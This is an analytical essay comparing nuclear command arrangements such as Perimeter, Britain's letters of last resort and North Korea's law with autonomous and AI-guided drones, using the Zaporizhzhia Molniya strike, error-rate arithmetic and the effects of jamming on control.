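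Sources disagree about the fourth step. In 1993 Blair wrote that the team only had to "carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, later said it was not fully automatic, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* By 2007 Blair was also calling the system semi-automatic.

Former Soviet officials also contradicted one another in interviews with BDM, a Pentagon contractor. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* discusses BDM's 1995 study. One general described a system that would launch everything automatically once sensors triggered it. Another said the Soviet Union had considered automatic triggers and rejected them as too dangerous.

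Blair's best physical evidence is a test on 13 November 1984. A command rocket launched from southern Russia relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The test showed that the rocket could relay the order and that the missile would launch in response, but not whether the people in the bunker were free to refuse.

In most later accounts people make the decision, and even in Blair's version they must do something before the order can go out. They could therefore withhold consent, whatever their instructions say, but they would have little basis for doing so. They would know that the sensors had registered an explosion and that nobody in Moscow was answering, and they would have few other ways to find out what had happened.

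Requiring both an explosion and a lost link to the general staff makes a false trigger less likely than requiring only one, because a broken cable does not produce radiation and an earthquake does not necessarily cut that link. However, a single warhead that hit Moscow by accident could produce both signals, and Perimeter would then launch a massive salvo. RAND treats a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war between Russia and the United States.

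Yarynich argued that Perimeter also made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and the leader died. Without it, the leader might feel forced to launch before the missiles landed. The argument is sound if the leader would otherwise have launched on warning, because an explosion on home soil is much better evidence of an attack than a radar signal. If the leader would have waited anyway, switching on Perimeter only adds a new way to start a war during a crisis, when Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was highest.

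Moscow kept the system secret for many years, and it could not have deterred anyone who did not know about it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that the system existed and was still in service. According to Ryabikhin, officials have revealed almost nothing else, and claims that the system now runs on artificial intelligence are unconfirmed.

### A British letter and a North Korean law

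Britain relies on a handwritten "letter of last resort," which Feaver and Geers describe as a note from the prime minister telling a submarine commander what to do in a nuclear war. The letter normally stays locked in a safe until it is destroyed, presumably unread, at the end of the submarine's tour.

The letter largely solves the problem of secrecy. Everyone may know that it exists, but an enemy who kills the prime minister can't know whether it orders retaliation. The submarine's commander can't know either, and has no permission to retaliate, until the safe is open. This is an important difference from Eisenhower's instructions, which told American commanders in peacetime what they could do, so a disloyal one could have claimed that the conditions were met.

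The letter provides authority but not the physical ability to fire. Arceneaux reports that Britain turned down American PALs and trusted its officers' professionalism instead. Like the Furtherance plan, the letter records a decision made before anyone knows who has attacked or why.

In September 2022, North Korea published a law that gives its leader "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. The law also calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. This provision is presumably meant to discourage South Korea and the United States from trying to kill Kim Jong Un at the start of a war.

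The word "automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders, so it doesn't show that North Korea has built a machine like Perimeter. The law goes further than Perimeter in one respect, because it requires neither a nuclear explosion nor the leader's death. A conventional strike on a headquarters might be enough to trigger retaliation, and officers would have to judge whether the command system was in danger.

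The law may also be hard to carry out. According to Arceneaux, a central party committee holds the warheads in peacetime and releases them to the missile units on the leader's order. If Kim died before giving that order, the units might have no warheads to fire. To make the threat work, he would have to release the warheads early in a crisis, when an accident or a frightened officer could do the most damage.

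### When control passes down

Arceneaux classifies nuclear forces by when lower-level commanders gain the ability to use the weapons. He applies the scheme to Russia, China and North Korea:

| Type of control | When commanders gain the ability to fire | Arceneaux's examples | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | None of the three | Accidental or unauthorised use at any time |
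| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Russia, North Korea | Preparations that look like the start of an attack |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis, after heavy fighting | China | A first strike that arrives before the weapons are ready |

The classification concerns the ability to fire, whereas Eisenhower's instructions gave the authority to fire. A general with pre-delegated authority may still be unable to fire because the weapons are locked.

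Arceneaux considers China's arrangements the least dangerous in a crisis. China has historically stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and a political commissar releases them only on instructions from the top leadership. The drawback is that an enemy might destroy much of the force before China could use it. China is now investing heavily in a larger arsenal and may not keep these arrangements.

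Conditional control can cause escalation even if nobody disobeys. Suppose North Korea mistakes a large US and South Korean exercise for preparations to invade, and starts fitting warheads to missiles. American intelligence sees this and has to judge whether an attack is coming. If the United States strikes first, North Korea will probably fire whatever survives. Both sides would have acted out of fear, though neither wanted a nuclear war at the outset.

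The Russian case depends on a claim that is probably wrong. Arceneaux states that Russia keeps warheads separate from its ballistic missiles in peacetime and would move them out of 12 central storage sites early in a crisis. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) writes that at the arsenal's peak the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads deployed with delivery systems on alert. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia still kept thousands of strategic warheads ready for immediate launch. Ryabikhin describes missile posts with almost 6,000 officers on duty. Perimeter would also make little sense if the missiles it launched had no warheads.

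The most likely explanation is a confusion between two kinds of weapon. One of Arceneaux's sources for the storage sites is about non-strategic weapons, which have a shorter range and are meant mainly for the battlefield. Storing these centrally and releasing them early in a crisis would fit his category of conditional control. But the crews of Russia's long-range missiles appear to have complete weapons in peacetime, and they can't fire them because they lack the codes. Blair added that the general staff held all the codes needed for a full attack, whatever the public believed about the president's briefcase. A single label for the whole country hides this difference in how Russia controls the two kinds of weapon.

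### Survey experiments on automated threats

An automatic system might also make a state's threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, because others expect the leader to back down. A computer would back down only if somebody had programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments with British participants to test whether people find automated threats more convincing. The first used 800 members of the public in September 2023, the second about 1,060 in February 2024, and the third 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024.

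All of them read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without openly threatening nuclear use. Participants then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO if it did so. Either people would decide whether to launch, or an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack. Each member of the public read one of these two threats, chosen at random, while the MPs read both in random order.

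The wording also changed between experiments. In the first, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants explicitly that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They removed this statement from the other two, partly because a real system might include an override. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to back down | Belief in accidental use |
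|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points fewer supported crossing the line | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. After the vague warning in the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, since they increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

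Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to back down, although they did not think it made a nuclear strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker. The MPs may also have thought that they could more easily justify retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. The experiment did not test either explanation. The estimate is imprecise, since a difference of 9 points among 117 people comes to about ten or eleven MPs.

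In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". They put the increase in the public's belief that Russia would fire at over 13 points, not 12.3. They refer to a sample of more than 1,000, so the higher figure probably comes from the second experiment.

Surveys like these can isolate the effect of automation on how people judge a threat. History cannot, because no state has openly made an automated threat. MPs' answers are also more useful than the public's for predicting what politicians might do. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public nearly always responded in the same direction. But they also cite studies that found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and the MPs they surveyed differed from the public on two of the three measures.

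It is much harder to infer what a prime minister would do. Most MPs will never make such a decision. The participants answered alone, without advisers, calls from allies or any personal danger, and these differences could make a real leader more cautious or more defiant. They also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have to wonder whether Russia was bluffing. The 2026 article acknowledges that such a system would be extremely hard to verify, since no state is likely to show a rival its source code.

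The experiments also measured only the reactions of the threatened side, so they cannot show whether a leader would accept the risk of handing a nuclear decision to a computer. According to the article, most leaders would probably refuse. The scenario differed from the one for which the Soviet Union built Perimeter. It involved an aggressor trying to keep what it had seized, while Perimeter was meant to ensure retaliation after a nuclear attack had destroyed the leadership.

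## What changes when the weapon selects its own target

Perimeter could pass on a launch order after the Soviet leaders were dead, but people had chosen the missiles' targets beforehand. An autonomous weapon selects its target after launch. The commander approves an engagement envelope, which sets the area, the period, the types of target and the conditions. For instance, a commander might let a drone attack any vehicle with a transmitting radar in a certain valley over the next two hours, unless the vehicle is within 500 metres of a building.

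In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar and can first consider whether that radar is in a city. The Harpy, a drone that can circle for more than two and a half hours, searches a wide area and dives into a radar when it finds one. Its operators need only a rough idea of where radars might be, so they can weigh the military value and the danger to civilians for the area as a whole, but not for each radar.

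Launching a Harpy therefore resembles pre-delegation. Eisenhower listed the kinds of attack that would justify a nuclear response, and a drone commander lists the kinds of object that the drone may hit. Both authorize force before they know the circumstances, and both may fail to foresee a situation. The Furtherance plan did not allow for a war in which only one of two communist powers had attacked. The radar rule above would allow an attack on a weather radar mounted on a lorry. A general with pre-delegated authority could notice such a gap and hold back, but an autonomous system, as Scharre points out, cannot step outside its instructions and use common sense.

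The always requirement now means that the weapon must find and attack the targets the commander intended, and the never requirement means that it must attack nothing else.

| | Nuclear force | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The president's order, or instructions given in advance | The commander's decision to launch within an envelope |
| Protection against the wrong user | Codes, locks and the two-person rule | Control over who can launch the weapon and set its envelope |
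| Judgement that the facts justify firing | Warning sensors, then officers and the president | Sensors and recognition software on the weapon |
| Typical failed release | A valid order does not arrive, or the crew cannot carry it out | The weapon overlooks a real target |
| Typical wrongful release | An accident, a rogue crew or a false warning | A proper launch that ends at the wrong object |

### Recognition instead of access

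Avin and Amadae describe the nuclear version of the two demands as a computer security policy. Authorised people must always be able to detect a threat and launch a response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch. Much of this policy is access control, which depends on who gives the command. A PAL checks whether a code is correct, and engineers can specify the correct code exactly.

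A lock on a drone would stop a thief or an unauthorised soldier from launching it, but it would not stop the drone from hitting a bus after an authorised person launches it properly. That risk depends on how well the drone recognises targets, and nobody can list every image that counts as a tank, because tanks appear in mud, under nets, half hidden and from every angle.

Nuclear warning systems also make recognition errors, but people decide whether to act on a warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) recounts how a Soviet early-warning system showed an American attack in 1983, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. An autonomous weapon recognizes its target after the last human decision.

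Machine learning makes recognition harder to check. Avin and Amadae explain that a developer can inspect rules written by hand, but can't examine learned behaviour to the same degree. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment with image classifiers that generally identified objects as well as people did. The classifiers also labelled some patterns of static and wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A rule that required 99 per cent confidence before an attack would not have filtered out those mistakes. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but a high confidence score is still only the software's own estimate of how likely it is to be right.

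Even a weapon that recognizes targets perfectly could attack something its commander would not want hit. If friendly troops captured a tank that morning, a drone could identify the tank correctly and still attack it because the envelope allows it. Engineers can measure misidentification by testing the software on labelled pictures. To measure a mismatch between the envelope and the commander's intention, they would have to know what the commander would have said about cases that nobody mentioned.

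A wider envelope also gives the software more chances to be wrong. Suppose a seeker mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for a radar. A missile that passes five such objects has about a 0.5 per cent chance of targeting one of them. A drone with the same software has a 39 per cent chance if it passes 500 without finding a real radar first.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian attack drone called a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* reported two dead and nine wounded that day. The death toll later rose to three: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August the New York Times reported that artificial intelligence had guided the drone to its final target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International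 Studies, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

According to Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks would select the object to hit. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached the tanks. The investigators believe that it had already selected them.

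Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) lists their evidence:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars.
- The data on the minicomputer were unencrypted and included images of the terrain, which could keep the drone on course.
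- The code showed which kinds of target the software had learned to recognise and attack.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering, but they don't show that the drone selected a target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates needs no antenna either. The terrain images are consistent with either target selection or stored coordinates. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own but told the newspaper that they have many uses, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Only the code bears directly on target selection, and the account of what it contained comes from experts from a country at war with Russia.

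It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza writes that the readable minicomputer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, whereas Tu.no writes that Ukraine analysed drones that had not exploded. Officials showed reporters two largely intact drones with the module inside, but Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. The investigators may therefore have inferred what the fatal drone did from other drones of the same type.

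That inference is reasonable. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the strike, and says that Russia had been testing such drones in the area since May. Three days before the deaths, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia was already using them on a large scale. The drone probably had no pilot and carried software for selecting targets. It is much less certain that the software had selected a tank before the drone hit the wall.

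If the Ukrainian account is right, neither a lock nor better recognition would have saved the three people. The operators presumably had authority to launch, and the software was programmed to find the kind of target they wanted. The drone made a navigation error and failed to get round a building, but the decision to send it to a petrol station, where civilians were likely to be, mattered more. That decision seems deliberate, since KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* reported that Russia had "again" attacked a petrol station, and 24 Канал's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* (2026) had already reported another such attack, which wounded three people.

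A Russian commander may have seen the strike as a near miss on a valid target. A weapon violates the never requirement when it hits something the authority didn't mean it to hit, so the requirement doesn't protect civilians from a commander who accepts their deaths. That protection has to come from the law of war. Autonomy did remove one last chance of restraint, because a pilot watching the camera might have seen people and turned away, though the pilot might also have steered round the building and hit the propane.

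### Autonomy as a matter of degree

News reports called the Molniya fully autonomous, but people had chosen the petrol station, and the software only had to pick an object there. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, argue that autonomy is a spectrum reflecting how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. They say it depends on how people use the weapon as well as on the technology. They complain that people use the same few terms for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill and when. Horowitz said in an interview in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means.

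The engagement envelope gives a rough way to compare how much discretion weapons have, since each of its dimensions can be wide or narrow. The Molniya had less discretion than a Harpy, which can search a wide area for hours. A drone with a short list of permitted targets has less than one with a long list.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that autonomy in weapons has a long history. Their examples begin with John Hays Hammond's "electric dog" of 1916, a light-seeking machine that he promised would guide boats and torpedoes to their targets. Later examples include the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, the guided bombs that the United States dropped on bridges in Vietnam, and, from the 1980s, the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns, which can detect incoming threats and fire at them faster than any human.

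Only Patriot and the naval guns on this list select their own targets. The bombs in Vietnam steered themselves to bridges that people had already identified, and the bombsight helped a crew hit a target it had chosen. Patriot and the naval guns defend a known place against objects already in flight, whereas a drone that searches a town for propane tanks has to tell apart many more kinds of object. The history shows that armed forces can accept some autonomy, but it is weaker evidence of how much.

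Nuclear control also comes in degrees, so the idea of a spectrum does not weaken the comparison. States hand over the ability to fire at different times, and Eisenhower kept changing how much his generals could do with it. But the spectrum makes a single rule for all autonomous weapons harder to defend, since a weapon whose envelope is one petrol station needs different precautions from one whose envelope is a whole province.

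### Damage before a person can intervene

Scharre proposed measuring a weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it could do, if it began to go wrong, before a person could correct it. This depends on the weapon's warhead, surroundings, rate of attack, ammunition and range, and on how long a person needs to notice the fault and act. Scharre applied the measure to four radar-hunting weapons, two of them hypothetical, and supposed that all four used the same faulty software.

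| Weapon | What a person approves | Wrong targets one weapon could hit before correction |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | An attack on a known or likely radar | One, near the intended radar |
| Harpy | Attacks on radars in a wide area | One, anywhere in that area |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Each target | One, if the operator then stops approving |
| Drone that needs no approval (hypothetical) | Attacks on radars in a wide area | As many as it has missiles |

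A person who approves each attack may not prevent the first mistake but can keep it from being repeated. Operators who discover a fault in their Harpy drones can stop launching them, but may be unable to recall those already in the air. Similarly, each Molniya drone could hit only one thing, but the six or so in the group had no antennas and so could not receive an order to stop.

Identical weapons may all fail at once because they run the same software, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Scharre therefore wants planners to add up the damage that all weapons of the same type in use at one time could do. He mentions eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific.

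Testing cannot find every such fault. According to figures Scharre quotes, even rigorous testing leaves at least one error in every 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program as long as the F-35 fighter's, which has more than 20 million lines, would contain about 2,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody would know which ones were harmful.

Damage potential measures how bad a failure could become, but not how likely it is. Weapons that can each hit only one thing may still do great harm if their owner launches thousands and many of them go wrong. Scharre also assumed that the weapons could do their basic job under most conditions. In 2016 he wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", but Russia and Ukraine are now both testing them in combat.

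### Ten errors a day

Suppose an army makes 1,000 autonomous attacks a day, and 1 per cent of them hit something the commander did not intend. That is ten wrongful releases a day, or about 3,650 a year. To have only one a year, the army would need an error rate of about one in 365,000. Nuclear designers aimed for a one-in-a-billion chance of accidental detonation per weapon lifetime in normal conditions. If the army achieved one in a billion per attack, it could expect one wrongful release about every 2,700 years.

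The two figures differ greatly in scale, but they also measure different things. The nuclear limit of one in a billion applies to faulty components. No such standard exists for a launch on a false warning, the closest nuclear equivalent of a recognition error. Warhead engineers multiply the failure rates of two strong links to estimate the chance that both fail, but drone designers cannot do this with two recognition programs, because programs trained on similar pictures may make the same mistakes.

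Very different risks can also produce an average of ten mistakes a day. If the errors are independent, the army makes about ten mistakes every day. If a shared fault makes every attack go wrong on one day in 100, the long-run average is still ten, but 1,000 mistakes happen in a single day. Scharre intends his total for the whole fleet to capture the second case.

Whether a 1 per cent error rate is too high depends partly on the alternative. If human pilots hit the wrong object 2 per cent of the time in the same conditions, software with a 1 per cent error rate would halve the number of mistakes. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons without human involvement, while some experts argue that they are safer. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail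 less often than one under human control, but warns that a failure across a whole fleet could still be catastrophic.

### Cheaper errors and costlier restraint

The most obvious reason to accept a higher error rate in drones is that their mistakes are usually far less destructive than nuclear ones. A drone's mistake may kill three people, while a single warhead could kill a million. But if each of the 3,650 wrongful releases killed one person, the annual toll would be about the same as the expected toll from a 0.4 per cent yearly chance of a launch that killed a million. These expected tolls don't account for the chance to correct errors. An army can change its software after the first few hundred deaths, but a nuclear launch may leave nobody able to learn from it.

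Frequent use also reveals faults that nuclear forces can only guess at. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a system for detecting nuclear attacks on simulated data because there are so few real attacks, whereas a drone force gets real data every day. If attacks are independent, about 3,000 in a row without an error are enough to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. An army making 1,000 attacks a day could collect that evidence in three days, but it would need about 8,000 years to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion.

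But somebody has to find out what each drone hit. A drone without an antenna sends back no pictures, and the explosion usually destroys its records. Ukrainian investigators, who had the wreckage, may have learned more about how the Molniyas behaved than the people who launched them did. The enemy also changes its camouflage and decoys, so last month's error rate may no longer hold. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, which makes them less likely to look for errors, and sometimes to trust it too little later. Daily use should correct both tendencies sooner if users learn what the drones hit.

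The always requirement also matters more in daily battle than in a force that may never receive a valid order. If a drone fails to attack an artillery piece, the gun keeps firing and may kill more soldiers. In the earlier example of three officers, requiring all three to act was better than requiring two only when Sah and Stiglitz's ratio exceeded about 9,800. If a drone meets ten misleading objects for every real target, and hitting one is five times as bad as missing a target, the ratio is 50. With judges as reliable as those officers, the stricter rule would then cause more harm than it prevented.

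These differences rule out copying nuclear standards of reliability or nuclear reluctance to fire, but the problem has the same structure. Commanders still authorize force before they know the facts. A stricter test for releasing a weapon still means that more weapons fail to release when they should, and a fault shared by several safeguards still defeats them all, even if they look independent.

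### Before the fighting starts

The nuclear comparison is closest in a crisis, before anyone has fired. Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force because it cannot return, but a drone that can return may be sent on patrol without that decision. Scharre warns that sending an armed, fully autonomous drone on patrol before a war could leave the decision to start one to the drone. He thinks states might do this in a tense period because it puts no pilot at risk and the drone could react quickly or defend itself if the enemy jammed its communications.

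Horowitz and Kahn separate the decision to begin a military operation from the later choice of targets and the use of particular weapons. One attack by an autonomous drone on patrol could settle all three. The drone might correctly identify an enemy warship and sink it in a week when both governments were trying to avoid a war.

Drones and nuclear weapons are more alike in tense peacetime encounters. A single mistaken strike could do far more harm than the loss of the object it destroys. Combat experience does little to prepare the software for these encounters, in which a ship may become a legitimate target overnight. And until shooting starts, a weapon that fails to fire usually does little harm. A commander could let the drone patrol but require human consent for every shot until the fighting began, accepting that the enemy's first attack might destroy the drone.

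## Jamming and the loss of the operator's link

Requiring a person's consent for every shot works only while the drone and its operator can communicate. A jammer breaks the link by broadcasting strong radio noise on the frequencies they use, and hills, buildings and faulty radios can break it too. If the link fails, the drone follows the default its designers and commander chose.

The cheapest drones have no default behavior for when they lose the operator's link. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas. The team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carried up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The pilot watched the drone's camera feed through goggles and steered the drone into the target. To save money, the builders left out satellite navigation, a compass and inertial sensors, so a drone that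 lost its radio signal could not find its way home and usually crashed. Pilots who expected to lose the signal near the ground would climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia carried it there.

### What a weapon can do after link loss

A drone with better sensors and a small computer has at least five options. The table ranks them by the two errors, starting with the option most likely to cause a failed release.

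| Action after link loss | Failed release | Wrongful release |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruct | Highest, because the drone is gone | Low, apart from blast and debris where it comes down |
| Return to base | High, though the crew can send it out again | Lowest, if it can navigate |
| Loiter and wait for the link | Medium, depending on how long the jamming lasts | Low while it waits |
| Finish an attack on a target a person chose | Low | Medium, because the scene may change or the software may lose the target |
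| Search for a new target | Lowest | Highest |

Self-destruction looks worse on both counts than returning, but it prevents the enemy from capturing the drone, studying its software or following it back to its crew. Loitering only postpones the choice, because the drone needs a second default for when its battery runs out.

Finishing an attack is much less risky than searching for a new target. If a pilot chose a tank ten seconds before the link failed, the software only has to keep following that tank, and the commander very probably still wants it hit. A drone searching for a new target has to judge an object that nobody has looked at. Under the rule for acting on silence, the same losses could therefore justify finishing an attack but not starting a new one.

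*Stop Saying "AI" (2026)* describes weapons that become autonomous only when they lose contact with their operators. Such a weapon might need human consent while the link works and select its own targets when the link fails. An enemy who jammed the link would then make the weapon autonomous at a time and place the enemy chose. ARI, an American policy group, calls lost communications the strongest operational case for removing people from immediate control. It also points out that the risk of an unintended attack is highest then, because nobody can recall the weapon.

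A time limit can partly replace a recall order. In a fictional example in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an unarmed search-and-rescue drone loses contact in the mountains. An order cancelling the mission takes effect only once the link returns, but the drone's authority still lapses when it reaches limits set in the mission plan. An attack drone could have a similar limit, such as permission to finish an attack only within one minute of losing the link. The US directive on autonomy requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits to stop or get input from its operator, and a drone without a link can only stop.

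### Why aborting invites jamming

Jamming pushes designers towards weapons that can complete an attack on their own. Suppose that 60 of every 100 piloted drones hit their targets when nobody jams them, and that all of them abort when jammed. Jamming then prevents 60 hits for every 100 drones. If the drones could finish their attacks without a link to the operator, and still hit 60 times, jamming would prevent no hits.

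How much the drone must do without its operator depends on the jammer's range. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers with powerful generators disrupt much wider areas.

A drone can hit a target despite a portable jammer if its pilot chooses the target before the drone enters the jammed area. Software in Ukrainian drones can typically lock on to a target about a kilometre away in combat. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that kilometre in 36 seconds and spends the last 11 inside a 300-metre jammed area.

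This does not work if the jammed area is many kilometres wide, because the pilot may lose the picture before seeing any target. One Ukrainian targeting system, the VGI-9, has a "cruise control" for such cases. The pilot switches it on when the screen shows heavy interference, and the drone holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area and the pilot can take over again. If the target is deep inside the jammed area, the remaining choices are to give up or to let the drone search.

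Designers can also make the drone harder to jam by extending the range at which its software locks on. CSIS reports that this range has grown from 300 metres to as much as two kilometres in good conditions. But a longer range makes a wrongful release more likely. From two kilometres, the target looks smaller on the screen when the pilot chooses it, and the drone then flies for 72 seconds. That gives an ambulance twice as long to arrive beside the tank as a one-kilometre lock would.

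### How often jamming defeats piloted drones

Jajcay kept a record of his team's sorties. The last row of the table is 100 minus the sum of the other rows, assuming those rows do not overlap.

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Brought down by enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Brought down by Ukrainian jamming without warning | About 3% |
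| Failed because of interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Other failures, such as pilot error or a flat battery | Up to about 10% |

Enemy jammers brought down 31 per cent of sorties, and about 62 per cent of the rest succeeded. If the jammed drones had done equally well, the team would have hit its target on 62 per cent of all sorties instead of 43, so enemy jamming prevented about 19 hits for every 100 launches.

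The true effect could be larger or smaller. The team declined some missions because of jamming, bad weather or technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent. But commanders sometimes insisted on a launch when enemy jammers were almost certainly operating, which increased the number of drones lost. The records also cover only one team in one of the most active sectors of the front, and Jajcay does not give the number of sorties.

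The operators whom CSIS interviewed estimated that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Jajcay's 43 per cent falls within the range for skilled pilots, so the two sources may be consistent.

Jamming also hurts the side that uses it. Ukrainian infantry with portable jammers often switched them on as soon as they heard a drone, before they knew whose it was. Russian drones could not fly while Russian jammers were operating. An army that jams continuously to protect itself therefore gives up many of its own attacks.

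### Guidance in the last stretch of flight

Ukrainian companies sell guidance modules that take over once a person has chosen a target. To use one of them, the VGI-9, a pilot first enters a PIN that activates the targeting function, so an enemy who captures the drone cannot use it. The PIN works much like a permissive action link (PAL). The pilot then flies to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on. The software steers from there, though the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives.

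Another company, The Fourth Law, sells a module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network corrects the target's outline as the target moves. The pilot has already chosen the target, so the software does not need to interpret the battlefield.

CSIS reports that such guidance raises the success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent and cuts the number of drones needed for each target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are consistent, since a 12 per cent success rate means about eight drones per hit on average, and a 75 per cent rate means fewer than two.

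The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The report relies on interviews with military officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good results, and it does not describe a controlled comparison. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be less than double Jajcay's 43 per cent. Without any losses to enemy jamming, his team would still have reached only about 62 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, guidance would also have to correct many pilots' mistakes, and it cannot prevent failures caused by faulty warheads.

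An attack counts as a success if the drone lands within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius". The drone will probably hit the tank, though perhaps not where the armour is thinnest. A success rate also doesn't show how the failed attacks ended. If 25 drones in 100 fail, it matters a great deal whether they crash in a field or follow the wrong vehicle.

Few drones had this guidance at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military had an unpublished goal of getting guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. A million would have been less than a quarter of the 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukrainian companies were producing each year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research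 Centre.

Guided drones are no longer experimental, though no official figure for their share in 2026 appears to be public. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that Ukraine has deployed medium-range drones with AI guidance "en masse" against Russian supply lines. Analysts counted 130 strikes by medium-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. One model, the Hornet, costs around $5,000 and can fly up to 200 kilometres. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) describes footage of Hornets targeting lorries as far as 160 kilometres behind the front. Both sources call these drones semi-autonomous, which leaves it unclear how often a person confirms the target.

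### Protecting the link instead

If the link cannot fail, nobody has to choose what the weapon does without it. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video. A jammer cannot interfere with the cable, so the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the moment of impact, which makes both errors rarer. The drone can even land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle, with a person still deciding whether to attack it.

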